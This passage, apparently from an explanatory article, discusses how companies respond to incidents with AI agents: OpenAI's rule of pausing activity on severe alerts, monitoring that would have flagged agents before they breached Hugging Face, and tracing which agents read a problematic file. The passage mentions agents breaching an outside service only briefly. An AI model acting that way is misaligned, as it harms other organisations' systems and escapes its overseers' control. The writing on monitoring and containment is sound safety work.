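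How quickly a company can respond depends on who has authority to act. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted them more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such a pause is acceptable in a test but costly for a company whose agents answer customers. With records like Airlock's, the company could stop just the agents that had read the file and leave the rest running.

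A company can quarantine a file on its own systems, but it cannot recall the copies that customers have saved or that their agents have rewritten. It can still tell customers which file to look for and when it first appeared, so that they can search their own logs.
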